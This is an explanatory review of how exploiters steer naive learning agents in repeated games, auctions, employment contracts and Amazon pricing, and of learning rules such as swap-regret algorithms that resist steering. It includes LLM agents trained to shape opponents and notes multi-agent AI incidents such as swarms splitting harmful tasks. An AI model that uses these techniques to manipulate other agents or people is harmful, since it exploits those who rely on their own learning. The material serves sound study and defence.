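# How naive learning agents are exploited in finance and on social networks

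## What it means to exploit a naive learning agent

A naive learning agent is a program or person that adjusts its actions based on past results without modelling how others respond to it. Many trading programs are naive learners, as are the ranking algorithms of social networks and, much of the time, the networks' users. Another agent that works out how a learner adjusts can sometimes exploit it by giving it experiences that lead it to act against its own interest. Game theorists, economists and machine-learning researchers study this problem under several names, including manipulation, strategizing and opponent shaping, and a game with two coins illustrates most of it.

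### Losing every round by a sensible rule

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Suppose the learner earns 1 if the coins match and 0 if they differ, and the opponent earns the reverse. The learner keeps a running total of what heads and tails would each have earned so far and shows the one with the higher total, or heads if they are tied. The opponent knows this rule, computes the same totals, and shows the opposite side.

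| Round | Totals so far (heads, tails) | Learner shows | Opponent shows | Learner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | heads | tails | 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | tails | heads | 0 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | heads | tails | 0 |
| 4 | 1, 2 | tails | heads | 0 |

The pattern repeats for as long as the two keep playing. The payoffs match an example in a review by Hartline (2026), *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, where the learner's rule has the name Follow the Leader. After n rounds the learner has earned nothing, while either side of the coin, shown every time against the same opposing moves, would have earned about n/2. The standard measure of this shortfall is regret:

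regret per round = (total payoff of the best single action − total payoff of the learner) / number of rounds

Here it is about 1/2, and it does not shrink however long the game lasts.

Regret is a little artificial because it holds the opponent's moves fixed. If the learner had actually shown heads every time, the opponent would have shown tails every time, and the learner would still have earned nothing. Choosing by coin toss would have won half the rounds on average, whatever the opponent did. Hartline proves that no deterministic rule can avoid this problem, because an opponent who can compute the learner's next move can give that move a payoff of 0 and every other move a payoff of 1. Follow the Leader is still optimal when each round's payoffs come independently from one fixed distribution. It fails here only because the opponent chooses the payoffs in response to it.

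### How learners learn, and what they optimize

Learning programs are normally naive in this way. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) defines naive learners as agents that treat their opponent as a stationary part of the environment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes agents as typically trained this way, with each improving its own behaviour without regard to how its actions will change what the others learn.

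Most such agents use reinforcement learning. The program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and shifts towards the actions that have paid. Q-learning, a classical form of it, keeps a table with the expected value of each action in each situation. A simple repeated game has only one situation, so the update fits on one line, which Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin (2024), in *Strategizing against Q-learners*, give in symbols:

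new value = old value + α × (reward just received − old value)

The step size α sets how much one experience changes the values in the table. At their setting of 0.05, an action that starts at 0 and earns 1 rises to 0.05, and after a second success to 0.0975. The learner then chooses at random, strongly favouring actions with higher values. At their settings, a single success makes an action about 148 times as likely as one still at zero. Nothing in the table refers to other players, but a player who knows the payoffs, the formula and the moves so far can keep an exact copy of the table and use it to plan against the learner.

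That player is an exploiter, an agent that gains by predicting or steering a learner's behaviour. The gain is exploitation if it comes from the learner's predictability and leaves the learner worse off than a better response would have.

A learner's metric is the quantity it optimizes, and it stands in for the goal, which is what the learner's owner wants. In the coin game, the metric is the record of past payoffs and the goal is to win future rounds. The metric usually tracks the goal, but *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes how it can stop doing so when somebody optimizes it hard enough. Much of the paper concerns a single agent that spoils its own metric by optimizing it too hard. An exploiter spoils the learner's metric from outside, as the opponent in the coin game does by making sure that the side with the best record is the side about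 to lose.

### Competition, collusion and break-ins

An agent can lose to a rival without being exploited. A seller with lower costs can undercut another and take its customers without predicting anything, and the loser may have had no better reply. The contrast is cleaner in an experiment by Garcia Segura and colleagues, who trained copies of a small language model to play matching pennies, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Two naive learners came out about even, at −0.03 and 0.03 a round. When one instead trained across long stretches of play in which the other was updating, it earned 0.99 a round and the other lost 0.99. The game was equally competitive both times. The result held over five training runs, though with only one model.

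Steering can also benefit the learner. In Stag Hunt, where players get the larger prize only if both pursue it, the same method raised both players' average payoff from 1.30 to 3.96. Arslantas and colleagues likewise found that when three players' interests aligned, replacing one Q-learner with a player that planned around the other two raised every player's score from 0.1593 to 0.2396. Evidence of exploitation therefore has to show that the learner was harmed, not only that it was steered.

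In collusion, the players gain together at the expense of somebody outside the game. Pricing programs, for example, can drift into high prices without any agreement between their owners, and customers then pay more. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey by Hammond and colleagues, treats collusion as a separate category from miscoordination and conflict. Collusion can still turn into exploitation. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, Arslantas and colleagues found that two Q-learners cooperated about 95% of the time. Replacing one of them with a planner cut the rate to 60%. The planner nearly doubled its own score, from 0.1041 to 0.2051, by defecting while it got the learner to keep cooperating. A firm that runs a Q-learner in the hope of tacit collusion may therefore be exploited by a rival.

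Exploiting a learning agent is also different from breaking into a system. An exploiter makes moves that the system accepts from any participant, whereas an intruder who can rewrite the learner's records doesn't need to understand how it learns.

### Manheim's five failure modes

Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, sorted the ways in which optimizing agents can damage one another's results into five modes:

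- Accidental steering: several agents change a system in ways that at least one of them did not expect. Fishing fleets in separate regions each watch their local stock, and together they push the whole population past the point of collapse.
- Coordination failure: agents clash although their goals are compatible. Scientists who all want more knowledge put so much effort into competing for grants that less research gets done.
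- Adversarial optimization: an opponent uses its model of the victim to seek out situations in which the victim's own model works badly. A chess engine can learn which openings its opponent plays worst and choose those.
- Input spoofing and filtering: an opponent plants false evidence where the victim will learn from it, or hides true evidence. False reviews do this to a rating system.
- Goal co-option: an opponent gains control of the machine or data on which the victim relies. An attacker who changes a limited number of labels in a training set can badly degrade the program that learns from it.

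Of Manheim's five failure modes, adversarial optimization and input spoofing matter most for naive learners, because in both the opponent works through the victim's own learning. Accidental steering and coordination failure need no opponent, and goal co-option involves breaking into the victim's system. The two central modes differ only slightly. Manheim classifies starting a price movement with real trades as adversarial optimization, and starting one with orders the trader means to cancel as input spoofing. In an earlier forum post, *Some possible multi-agent Goodhart interactions*, he was unsure whether his five categories covered every case or whether they overlapped. In the paper, he calls the list "conceptually complete" but acknowledges that his examples mostly involve two parties and that larger groups may fail in more specific ways.

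In one of his toy models, an adversarial optimizer exploits a victim without falsifying any readings. The victim wants items of high true value, but sees only a noisy reading of each and takes the item with the highest one. The optimizer wants the victim to end up with low values, and can select cases in which the noise is large. The highest of many noisy readings is high in large part because of luck, so the victim's picks are worse than they look.

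### Why every model of the others has gaps

Manheim argues that failures like these are in some sense unavoidable. A learning system succeeds by approximating a pattern from the cases it has seen, without examining most of the possible ones. The approximation is least reliable far from those cases, which is where hard optimization tends to move the system. He also cites a theorem by the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. He concludes from this that control will be imperfect wherever the system is more complex than the model.

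Other agents make an environment much harder to model, as Manheim illustrates with poker. Texas Hold'em without betting has about 2.8 × 10¹² possible situations for two players and 3.3 × 10¹⁵ for three. Adding a restricted form of betting to the two-player game raises the number to the order of 10¹⁸, about the same as a four-player game without betting. Each bet also carries information about hidden cards, and a player who knows this can bet to mislead. A player's full model of an opponent would have to include the opponent's model of the player. Manheim observes that designers often treat the behaviour of other agents as noise, or assume that none of them is hostile.

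The argument shows that every model has gaps, but not that an opponent can find a particular gap and profit from it. In matching pennies, a player who tosses a coin has no model of the opponent and cannot be exploited, but wins only half the rounds on average, even against someone who always shows heads. In more complex games, an exploiter can steer even some learners that randomize, so randomizing does not always prevent exploitation.

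Manheim predicted from this reasoning that other agents will come to exploit many of the "successful but naive agents" now in use, and he argued that the people who build and run them should plan for it. He conceded that the failures seen by then were "minimally disruptive", but he attributed this to how rudimentary the agents were and expected worse as they grew more complex and numerous. He gave little evidence that exploitation had already begun. He relied on a single 2014 report from the US Congressional Research Service for finance and cited nothing for social networks, where he wrote only that bots were "likely" using similar strategies. The Cooperative AI Foundation has since written, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, that several once-hypothetical multi-agent threats have now occurred, including rogue swarms and attacks that split a harmful task into pieces. Those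 are mostly cases of agents combining, so they support his forecast about naive learners only loosely.

### An accident and an exploit on Amazon

In April 2011, two Amazon booksellers were offering new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology, for millions of dollars. The biologist Michael Eisen tracked the prices daily and described them in a blog post, *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), kept in the AI Incident Database. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival bordeebook, presumably to undercut it slightly. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and wanted a margin to cover buying a copy if someone ordered it.

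Either rule is reasonable if the rival's price stays fixed. Together, the two rules multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, each day, an increase of nearly 27%. At that rate, a copy listed at $135 would pass $23 million in just over seven weeks. The higher price peaked on 18 April. The next day, profnath cut its price to $106.23, and bordeebook followed with a cut to $134.97.

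This was an accident. Neither program modelled the other or gained from the spiral, and Manheim discusses it under accidental steering. The programs were fixed formulas rather than learners, though they made the learner's mistake of taking a rival's price as a given. It would have been an exploit if a third party had read the formulas and acted on them. Eisen admits that he and his acquaintances started thinking about exploiting the formulas as soon as they could predict the prices to five significant digits, and readers commenting on his post suggested that a buyer could use such rules to get discounts.

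Some Amazon sellers have apparently exploited their competitors' pricing software. *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies* (Hern, 2012) quotes the Financial Times on software that can, for example, keep a seller's price always $1 below its rivals'. According to the trade site Retail Customer Experience, citing a report from the same newspaper, some sellers broke Amazon's rules by opening dummy accounts with very low prices to drag down competitors' prices. Suppose a book sells for $100 and a dummy account lists it at $5. A program that undercuts by a dollar lowers its price to $4, and the dummy account's owner can then buy up the stock. The evidence for the practice is a secondhand press account without figures, so it shows how the practice works better than how widespread it was.

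### Three questions for any mechanism

The example of the dummy accounts suggests three questions to ask about every other case: what the learner relies on, what the exploiter must know, and who bears the loss. Here, the pricing program relies on sellers being willing to sell at the prices they list. The exploiter must know that the program follows the lowest listing, and the program's owner bears the loss.

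How much an exploiter needs to know about the learner varies a great deal. *Winning Without Observing Payoffs* (Blum and Dutz, 2024) studies games of wins, ties and losses in which the exploiter sees its opponent's moves but no payoffs, not even its own. If the opponent always plays the best reply to the exploiter's last move, the exploiter can learn every best reply by playing each of its n actions once and watching the response. It then wins every round after the first n + 1. The paper also shows how to beat Follow the Leader and a greedy relative of Q-learning in nearly every round. However, all of these opponents are deterministic, and in most cases the exploiter knows which kind of rule it faces. *The Deceptive Bandit Problem* (2026) considers a learner that experiments at random. There, the exploiter intercepts or infers how the learner explores, then uses that knowledge to distort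 the learner's estimates.

The most demanding forms of exploitation require the exploiter to know everyone's payoffs. Vundurthy, Kanellopoulos and colleagues (2021) work through the game below in *Intelligent Players in a Fictitious Play Framework*. The exploiter picks a row, the learner picks a column, and the exploiter's payoff is listed first.

| | L | B | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 6, 10 | 10, 7 | 8, 2 |
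| D | 5, 1 | 15, 8 | 7, 9 |

If both players respond to each other's past behaviour, they settle on U and L, where the exploiter gets 6 and the learner 10. The exploiter does better by repeating a cycle of one U and five Ds. The learner looks only at how often each move is played overall, so it plays B, which is a best reply to those frequencies. R is equally good, but the example assumes that the learner breaks ties in the exploiter's favour. The exploiter then averages 14.17 and the learner 7.83. A learner that noticed the cycle and played L against each U and R against each D would have averaged 9.17 against the same moves.

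The exploiter's gain of 8.17 a round is nearly four times the learner's loss of 2.17, so one is a poor guide to the other. The loss also doesn't always appear in the learner's own measure of performance. A ranking algorithm that optimizes clicks can score well on clicks that bots generate while readers get worse posts.

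## Steering a learner through its record of past rewards

The learner in matching pennies lost every round because its next move was certain. Standard learning algorithms avoid this by choosing at random, with better odds for actions that have paid more. A common one is multiplicative weights, also known as Hedge, which plays each action with a probability proportional to

exp(η × total payoff of that action so far)

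An action's total is what it would have earned if the learner had played it in every round, and the learning rate η sets how strongly the algorithm favours the action with the highest total. Hartline proves that with three actions, payoffs between 0 and 1 and a well-chosen learning rate, the expected regret after 10,000 rounds is at most about 0.02 per round. This bound shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer. Researchers call an algorithm no-regret if its average regret shrinks towards zero whatever the opponent does.

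A no-regret guarantee offers less protection than it seems to, because regret compares the learner with the best single action on the payoffs that occurred, and the exploiter helps choose those payoffs. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) points out that we can infer little from the guarantee about how much someone can gain by choosing the payoff sequence strategically. If an exploiter arranges for every action to do well in one part of the game and badly in another, so that no single action ends with a good total, a learner can match the best of them while earning almost nothing.

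### Mean-based algorithms

Most of the known ways to do this rely on a property that Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, defined and named. An algorithm is mean-based if it almost never plays an action whose total is well behind that of another:

if σᵢ < σⱼ − γT, then the probability of playing action i is at most γ

Here σᵢ is the total payoff of action i so far, T is the number of rounds in the game, and γ is a small number that goes to zero as T grows. With 10,000 rounds and γ = 0.01, the learner has at most a 1% chance of choosing an action that is more than 100 points behind another.

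Multiplicative weights is mean-based, and so are two other common no-regret algorithms, Follow the Perturbed Leader and Exp3. Follow the Perturbed Leader adds a random amount to each action's total past payoff, then plays the action with the highest sum. Exp3 is for learners that see only the payoff of the action they took. It divides that payoff by the probability of having chosen the action, so that its estimates for rarely tried actions are right on average. Follow the Leader, the rule that failed in matching pennies, is also mean-based, but it is not a no-regret algorithm.

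Under this definition, a point earned in the first round counts as much as one earned in the latest round. An action can therefore keep its lead long after it stops earning points, or remain far behind long after it has become the best choice.

### What a fixed strategy can earn

The usual benchmark for an exploiter is the Stackelberg value, the most a player can earn per round by announcing a fixed strategy, possibly a random mix of actions, to which the other player gives its best reply. In the earlier example where the exploiter repeated one U and five Ds, its average of 14.17 was the game's Stackelberg value.

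*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that an exploiter who knows the payoffs can get arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner. The main obstacle is ties, such as the one between B and R in the same example. The exploiter can break that tie in favour of B by playing U at random a fifth of the time instead of a sixth. The learner then averages 7.8 a round from B, 7.6 from R and 2.8 from L, while the exploiter's average falls slightly, from 14.17 to 14.

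Every round in which the learner plays something other than B now adds at least 0.2 to its expected regret. If its total regret over 10,000 rounds is 100, it played other actions in at most about 500 rounds. A no-regret learner's average regret goes to zero, so the share of rounds in which it plays other actions does too. The same proof works in other games if the learner has no action that another action, or mix of actions, always matches or beats. Without that condition, the exploiter might be unable to make its preferred reply the learner's only best one.

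The exploiter behaves the same way throughout, and the learner finds its best reply to that behaviour, so it doesn't matter here how the learner learns.

### Building up a lead and using it up

An exploiter that changes its behaviour over time can sometimes do much better. Deng and colleagues show that this cannot happen in constant-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, or in games where the learner has only two actions. Their example of a game where it does happen therefore gives the learner three actions. The exploiter picks a row, the learner picks a column, and the exploiter's payoff is listed first. The learner's payoff for Top and Left is a small positive number, here 0.01.

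| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The only good outcome for the exploiter is Bottom and Right. No fixed strategy can produce it often enough to be worthwhile:

- If the exploiter plays Top less than half the time, the learner's best reply is Mid, and the exploiter gets −2.
- If it plays Top between 50% and about 99% of the time, the best reply is Right. The exploiter then gets −2 from each Top and 2 from each Bottom, which averages to zero at best.
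- If it plays Top more often than that, the best reply is Left, and the exploiter gets 0.

The Stackelberg value is therefore 0. Suppose the game lasts 10,000 rounds and the learner is mean-based. The exploiter plays Top for the first 5,000 rounds and Bottom for the rest. The table shows the learner's running totals, assuming for simplicity that it always plays the action with the highest total.

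| After round | Left | Mid | Right | Learner plays next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50 | −5,000 | 0 | Left |
| 5,050 | 0 | −4,950 | 0 | Right |
| 7,500 | −2,450 | −2,500 | 0 | Right |
| 10,000 | −4,950 | 0 | 0 | (game over) |

During the first half, Left builds up a small lead and Mid falls far behind. Once the exploiter switches to Bottom, Left loses its lead within 50 rounds and the learner moves to Right. Mid would now earn the learner one point a round more than Right, but it starts 4,950 points behind and only catches up as the game ends. The exploiter earns nothing for 5,050 rounds and then 2 a round for 4,950 rounds, a total of 9,900. Deng and colleagues show that the exploiter earns about T in total against any mean-based learner, since the amount it loses when the learner switches actions gradually becomes negligible as the game gets longer.

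The exploiter played Top and Bottom equally often. Mixing them evenly throughout the game, which is a best fixed strategy for the exploiter, would have earned it nothing, so its entire gain came from the order in which it played them.

The learner earned 50 points from Left in the first half, lost them in the next 50 rounds, and then earned 0 a round from Right, for a total of 0. The best single action in hindsight, either Mid or Right, would also have earned 0, so the learner's regret is 0. Yet if it had played Mid wherever it played Right, against the same moves by the exploiter, it would have earned 4,950 points, or about T/2. Ordinary regret doesn't capture this loss because it compares the learner's total only with the totals from playing one action for the whole game, and Mid lost a point every round in the first half. A stricter measure called swap regret does capture it.

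### Steering as a control problem

The same game illustrates a general way for an exploiter to plan. Deng and colleagues observe that predicting a mean-based learner's next move requires almost nothing beyond the running totals. They treat these totals as the learner's state, like the position of a vehicle, and the exploiter's actions as the controls.

Only the gaps between totals matter, so two numbers describe the state of a learner with three actions. In the example, these are Left's and Mid's leads over Right. Each play of Top adds 0.01 to Left's lead and subtracts 1 from Mid's. Each play of Bottom subtracts 1 from Left's lead and adds 1 to Mid's. A map with these two numbers as coordinates has three regions, one for each action the learner might play.

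The exploiter wants to play Bottom while the state is in the region for Right, where both leads are negative. But playing Bottom from the starting point moves the state directly into the region for Mid, where the exploiter loses 2 a round. The exploiter therefore plays Top first, which moves the state far away from that region. These rounds earn nothing, but they allow the exploiter to play Bottom profitably for thousands of rounds as the state moves back.

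For a general game, the exploiter chooses a path made of several legs. On leg i it plays a mix αᵢ for a fraction tᵢ of the game, while the state stays in the region where the learner plays action bᵢ. The exploiter's average payoff is

U = Σ tᵢ × (exploiter's payoff from αᵢ against bᵢ)

Deng and colleagues prove that the best value of U over all paths is what an exploiter with a schedule fixed in advance can guarantee against every mean-based learner, to within an arbitrarily small error. They also narrow the search to paths that turn only at the borders between regions, because within a region only the average of the exploiter's actions matters. They conjectured that the best path either has at most as many legs as the learner has actions or repeats a cycle of at most that many legs, but left open how to compute it.

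*Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) later showed that steering a learner can be hard even for an exploiter who knows the payoffs, and knows that the learner uses multiplicative weights and at what learning rate. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient algorithm can always find a plan close to the best one, and the shortfall grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The proof turns a version of the travelling salesman problem into a game, so a fast way to steer the learner would also be a fast way to find near-optimal tours.

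Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis extended the result to a wide range of mean-based algorithms and showed that it holds even if the exploiter may randomize in every round. They start from a different hard problem, picking as many points in a network as possible with no two linked. In their game, the exploiter has to set up each point before it can collect a reward from it. Extra learner actions limit the reward if the exploiter sets up two linked points.

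These results give learners only limited protection. They concern worst cases, in specially constructed games whose size grows with the number of rounds. Assos and colleagues list several special cases with efficient solutions, including games in which each player has two actions. More importantly, an exploiter needs only a profitable plan, not the best one, and playing Top and then Bottom is a profitable plan that requires no computation.

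### Selling to a buyer that learns

The first exploit of this kind was an auction, studied by Braverman and colleagues, in which a seller offers one item to the same buyer in every round. In their example, the item is worth 1/4 to the buyer in half the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter of them and 1 in the rest. Only the buyer learns the value, at the start of each round. The average value is 1/2, but a seller who posts the same price every time can earn at most 1/4 a round, which prices of 1/4, 1/2 and 1 all achieve.

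The buyer runs a mean-based algorithm that keeps separate totals for each of the three values. The seller accepts only two bids. A bid of 0 wins nothing and costs nothing, while a bid of 1 always wins the item. The item is free for the first half of the game and costs 1 for the second half. The table shows what happens over 12,000 rounds. The total for bidding 0 is always 0, so the buyer bids 1 as long as the total for that bid is positive.

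| Value of the item | Total for bidding 1 after round 6,000 | Change per round afterwards | Buyer bids 1 until |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1,500 | −3/4 | round 8,000 |
| 1/2 | 3,000 | −1/2 | the end |
| 1 | 6,000 | 0 | the end |

The buyer pays 1 in every round from 6,001 to 8,000, so the seller earns 2,000. In the last 4,000 rounds, the buyer purchases only when the item is worth 1/2 or 1, which is half the time, and the seller earns another 2,000. The seller earns 4,000 in total, compared with 3,000 from the best fixed price.

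The buyer again has no regret. When the item was worth 1/4 or 1/2, the buyer broke even, which is no worse than bidding 0 throughout. Its whole surplus, about 1,500, came from free items that were worth 1. If it had taken the free items and then refused to pay more than an item was worth, it would have kept about 3,000.

The seller can raise its revenue to nearly the buyer's whole value, which is 6,000 in the example, by adding more possible bids. In the general version of the auction, each bid has a period of bargains followed by a period of overcharging. Braverman and colleagues time these periods so that the buyer takes the item in every round, whatever its value, and ends the game with almost no surplus. The seller can fix the schedule before the first round and does not need to know how often each value comes up.

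A buyer that never bids more than an item is worth is harder to exploit, but it can still be exploited. In the same example, the seller can let bids of 1/2 win from the start and bids of 1/4 win only after the first third of the game, with every winner paying its bid. When the item is worth 1/2, the buyer switches to the lower bid as soon as that bid starts winning. When the item is worth 1, the buyer never switches, because the higher bid already has a lead in total reward that lasts until the end. The seller earns 3,500 over 12,000 rounds, compared with 3,000 from a fixed price.

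Braverman and colleagues argue that it is obvious the buyer should stop overpaying only to someone who knows the seller's schedule. The buyer can't tell whether a run of high prices is the new norm or a temporary anomaly, and an algorithm that abandoned an option with a good record after every bad run would have other problems.

### Several buyers at once

With several buyers, the seller can collect the full value only by giving the item to whoever values it most in each round, which it has to infer from the bids. In *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers*, Cai, Weinberg and colleagues (2023) designed an auction that does this when all the buyers are mean-based and draw their values independently from the same distribution. Its revenue approaches the expected value of the item to the highest-value buyer.

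Their auction runs in phases. In the first half of each phase, the winner pays the second-highest bid, a format in which buyers do best by bidding their true values. In the second half, the winner also pays a surcharge of twice the gap between the two highest values. Suppose the item is worth 1 to the winner and 1/2 to the runner-up. In the first half, the winner pays 1/2, for a gain of 1/2. In the second half, it pays 1/2 plus a surcharge of 1, for a loss of 1/2. Its average surplus over the phase is zero. It keeps bidding through the second half because of the gains it recorded in the first.

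This cannot last, because other bids gradually come to look better to the buyer. Just as that happens, the seller starts a new phase and assigns a new bid to each possible value. Cai and colleagues call the auction "fairly impractical" and say they do not mean it as a guide for practice.

There is some evidence that real bidders resemble these models. Braverman and colleagues cite an empirical study of advertising auctions on Bing, which found that most bidders behaved roughly as no-regret learners would. But Cai and colleagues note that the study makes no claim about which algorithms the bidders used, so it doesn't show that they were mean-based. It also doesn't show that any seller has exploited them with a schedule of bargains and surcharges.

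Sellers can also be naive learners, and buyers can exploit them. *Learning in repeated auctions* (Nedelec, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2021) describes online advertising markets in which a few large firms bid on behalf of many advertisers, billions of times, with the same seller. If the seller uses past bids to set future minimum prices, such a firm may gain by bidding differently from its true values, because this distorts the data the seller learns from.

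### Paying a worker that learns

A similar scheme works in employment. Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues (2024), in *Contracting with a Learning Agent*, study an employer who pays a worker only when a task succeeds. Each success is worth 1 to the employer. In their example, the worker has three options:

- no effort, which costs the worker nothing and never succeeds
- medium effort, which costs 1/6 and succeeds half the time
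- full effort, which costs 1/2 and always succeeds

An employer using a fixed contract can earn at most 1/3 per round. One contract that achieves this pays the worker 2/3 for each success, which is just enough to make full effort worthwhile.

Against a mean-based worker, the employer can offer slightly more than 2/3 for the first half of the game and nothing for the second. When the pay stops, medium and full effort each have a total of about T/12. Full effort then loses 1/2 a round, so the worker drops it almost at once. Medium effort loses only 1/6 a round, so its total takes the whole second half to fall to zero, and the employer gets half a success a round without paying. The employer earns 5T/12 in total, compared with T/3 from the fixed contract. The worker ends with about 0, when it could have kept T/12 by stopping work as soon as the pay stopped.

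Guruganesh and colleagues call this a "free-fall" contract and prove that, for tasks that either succeed or fail, some contract of this form is the best possible against a mean-based worker. In some problems, both the employer and the worker earn more from the employer's best contract that changes over time than from the best fixed one.

### What the exploiter has to know

All of these schemes need many rounds, because the learner has to build up a record before the exploiter can take advantage of it. The exploiter also has to know roughly when the game will end. In the game with Top and Bottom, the exploiter would have earned nothing if the learner had left at half-time. If the game had run for another 5,000 rounds and the exploiter had kept playing Bottom, Mid would have taken the lead and the exploiter would have lost 10,000 points. A seller who gives items away for 6,000 rounds has no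 revenue if the buyer then leaves.

Guruganesh and colleagues were the first to study this limitation. They suppose that the employer doesn't know exactly when the game will end, only that it will last between some minimum number of rounds and several times as many. The employer wants to beat the best fixed contract by a given percentage whenever the game ends. However small the percentage, this is impossible if the range is wide enough. But for any given range, the employer can still guarantee some advantage if the game is long enough.

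The exploiter also has to know the learner's payoffs. In *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) consider an exploiter who knows only its own payoffs. They construct two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. Whatever the exploiter does, some no-regret learner can keep it well below the Stackelberg value in one of them, because the exploiter cannot infer the learner's payoffs accurately enough from the learner's behaviour. If the exploiter knows that the learner's update rule belongs to one of certain families, it can use a small share of the game to estimate the payoffs and then steer with a margin for error.

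A mean-based learner's long memory makes it easy to exploit when its payoffs are known, but it also slows the learner's response to anything new, so estimating unknown payoffs can take a very long time. Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023), in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, describe games in which the number of rounds needed to find the best fixed strategy grows exponentially with the number of actions.

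The schedules for the game, the auctions and the contract work against any mean-based learner, so the exploiter does not need to know the learner's formula or learning rate. However, the learner must keep using a mean-based rule until the end. Suppose the learner in the game with Top and Bottom cleared its totals halfway through. Mid would have the highest total after a single round of Bottom, and an exploiter that kept to its schedule would lose about 10,000 points in the second half instead of gaining 9,900.

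## Learning rules that resist steering

Clearing the learner's totals halfway through the game would protect it only from an exploiter who did not expect the reset. An exploiter who knew about it could play Top for 2,500 rounds and then Bottom for 2,500 in each half, and would still earn 9,900. To be safe against every schedule, a learner has to meet a stricter standard than ordinary regret.

### Swap regret

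Instead of comparing the learner with one action for the whole game, swap regret allows a different replacement for each action the learner played:

swap regret = max over π of Σₜ (payoff of π(aₜ) in round t − payoff of aₜ in round t)

Here aₜ is the learner's action in round t, and π is a list that gives every action a replacement, possibly the same action. In the game with Top and Bottom, the best list replaces Right with Mid and leaves Left unchanged, so the learner's swap regret is 4,950, although its ordinary regret is 0. A no-swap-regret algorithm is one whose swap regret per round goes to zero whatever the opponent does.

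Deng and colleagues prove that no exploiter can earn more than the Stackelberg value per round against such a learner in the long run. The proof groups the rounds by the learner's action. In the rounds where the learner played Right, for example, the exploiter used some mix of Top and Bottom. Right must have been a best reply to that mix, or very nearly, because otherwise replacing Right with another action would have raised the learner's total payoff and its swap regret would be large. The Stackelberg value is the most an exploiter can earn from any mix when the learner gives a best reply, so the exploiter averaged no more than that in those rounds. The same argument applies to the rounds where the learner played Left or Mid.

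In the example, each round of Bottom against Right earns the exploiter 2 and adds 1 to what the learner would have gained by playing Mid instead. The learner's swap regret can stay low only if there are about as many rounds of Top against Right, and the exploiter loses 2 in each of those. Since the exploiter earns nothing from Left and loses 2 from Mid, its average payoff cannot stay above the Stackelberg value of 0.

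A learning rule is non-manipulable if an exploiter gains nothing in the long run by changing strategy over time instead of using the best fixed one. No-swap-regret algorithms are non-manipulable. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025) note in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* that, conversely, every non-manipulable no-regret algorithm has no swap regret.

A construction by the computer scientists Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour turns an ordinary no-regret algorithm into one with no swap regret. It runs a separate copy of the algorithm for each action. The copy for Right weights each round by the learner's probability of playing Right in that round, and recommends what to play instead. The learner then chooses its odds so that drawing an action and switching to the recommended replacement would leave the probability of each action unchanged.

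This protection takes time to build up. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in a version for two actions with payoffs of 0 or 1, expected swap regret over T rounds is at most 4√T. This bound is 0.04 per round after 10,000 rounds and falls to 0.01 only after 160,000. In a short game, the exploiter may still profit from a changing strategy.

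### When ordinary regret is enough

Deng and colleagues prove that an exploiter gains nothing by changing strategy over time against any no-regret learner, including mean-based ones, if the game is constant-sum or the learner has only two actions.

In a constant-sum game, a learner's regret guarantee also limits how much the opponent can earn. Suppose a learner plays 10,000 rounds of matching pennies with a total regret of at most 100. The opponent must have shown one side of the coin at least 5,000 times, so the learner would have earned at least 5,000 by always showing that side. It therefore earned at least 4,900, which left the opponent at most 5,100, compared with a Stackelberg value of 5,000 over the whole game. The order of the opponent's moves doesn't matter, because the learner's guarantee depends only on how often each side came up. Follow the Leader could lose every round of the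 same game only because it is not a no-regret algorithm.

A learner with only two actions, such as heads and tails, can replace them in three ways: always play heads, always play tails, or exchange the two. Always playing heads changes only the rounds in which the learner played tails, and always playing tails changes only those in which it played heads. Exchanging them makes both changes, so its gain is the sum of the other two. A learner with no regret keeps both of those gains small, so it has no swap regret either. This argument fails with three actions, Left, Mid and Right, because the learner can replace Right with Mid while continuing to play Left.

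### Private information and several stages

The buyer that received free items and then overpaid also had only two possible bids, 0 and 1, yet the seller earned more than the best fixed price would have brought in. This case differs because the buyer knew the item's value and the seller did not. With three possible values and two bids, the buyer was effectively choosing among eight plans, such as "bid 1 unless the item is worth 1/4".

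This buyer has no swap regret if we consider each value separately, but it does if we consider whole plans. It followed the plan just quoted for the last 4,000 rounds, when the price was always 1. The item was worth 1/2 in a quarter of those rounds, and a plan that also refused to buy at that value would have saved the buyer 500.

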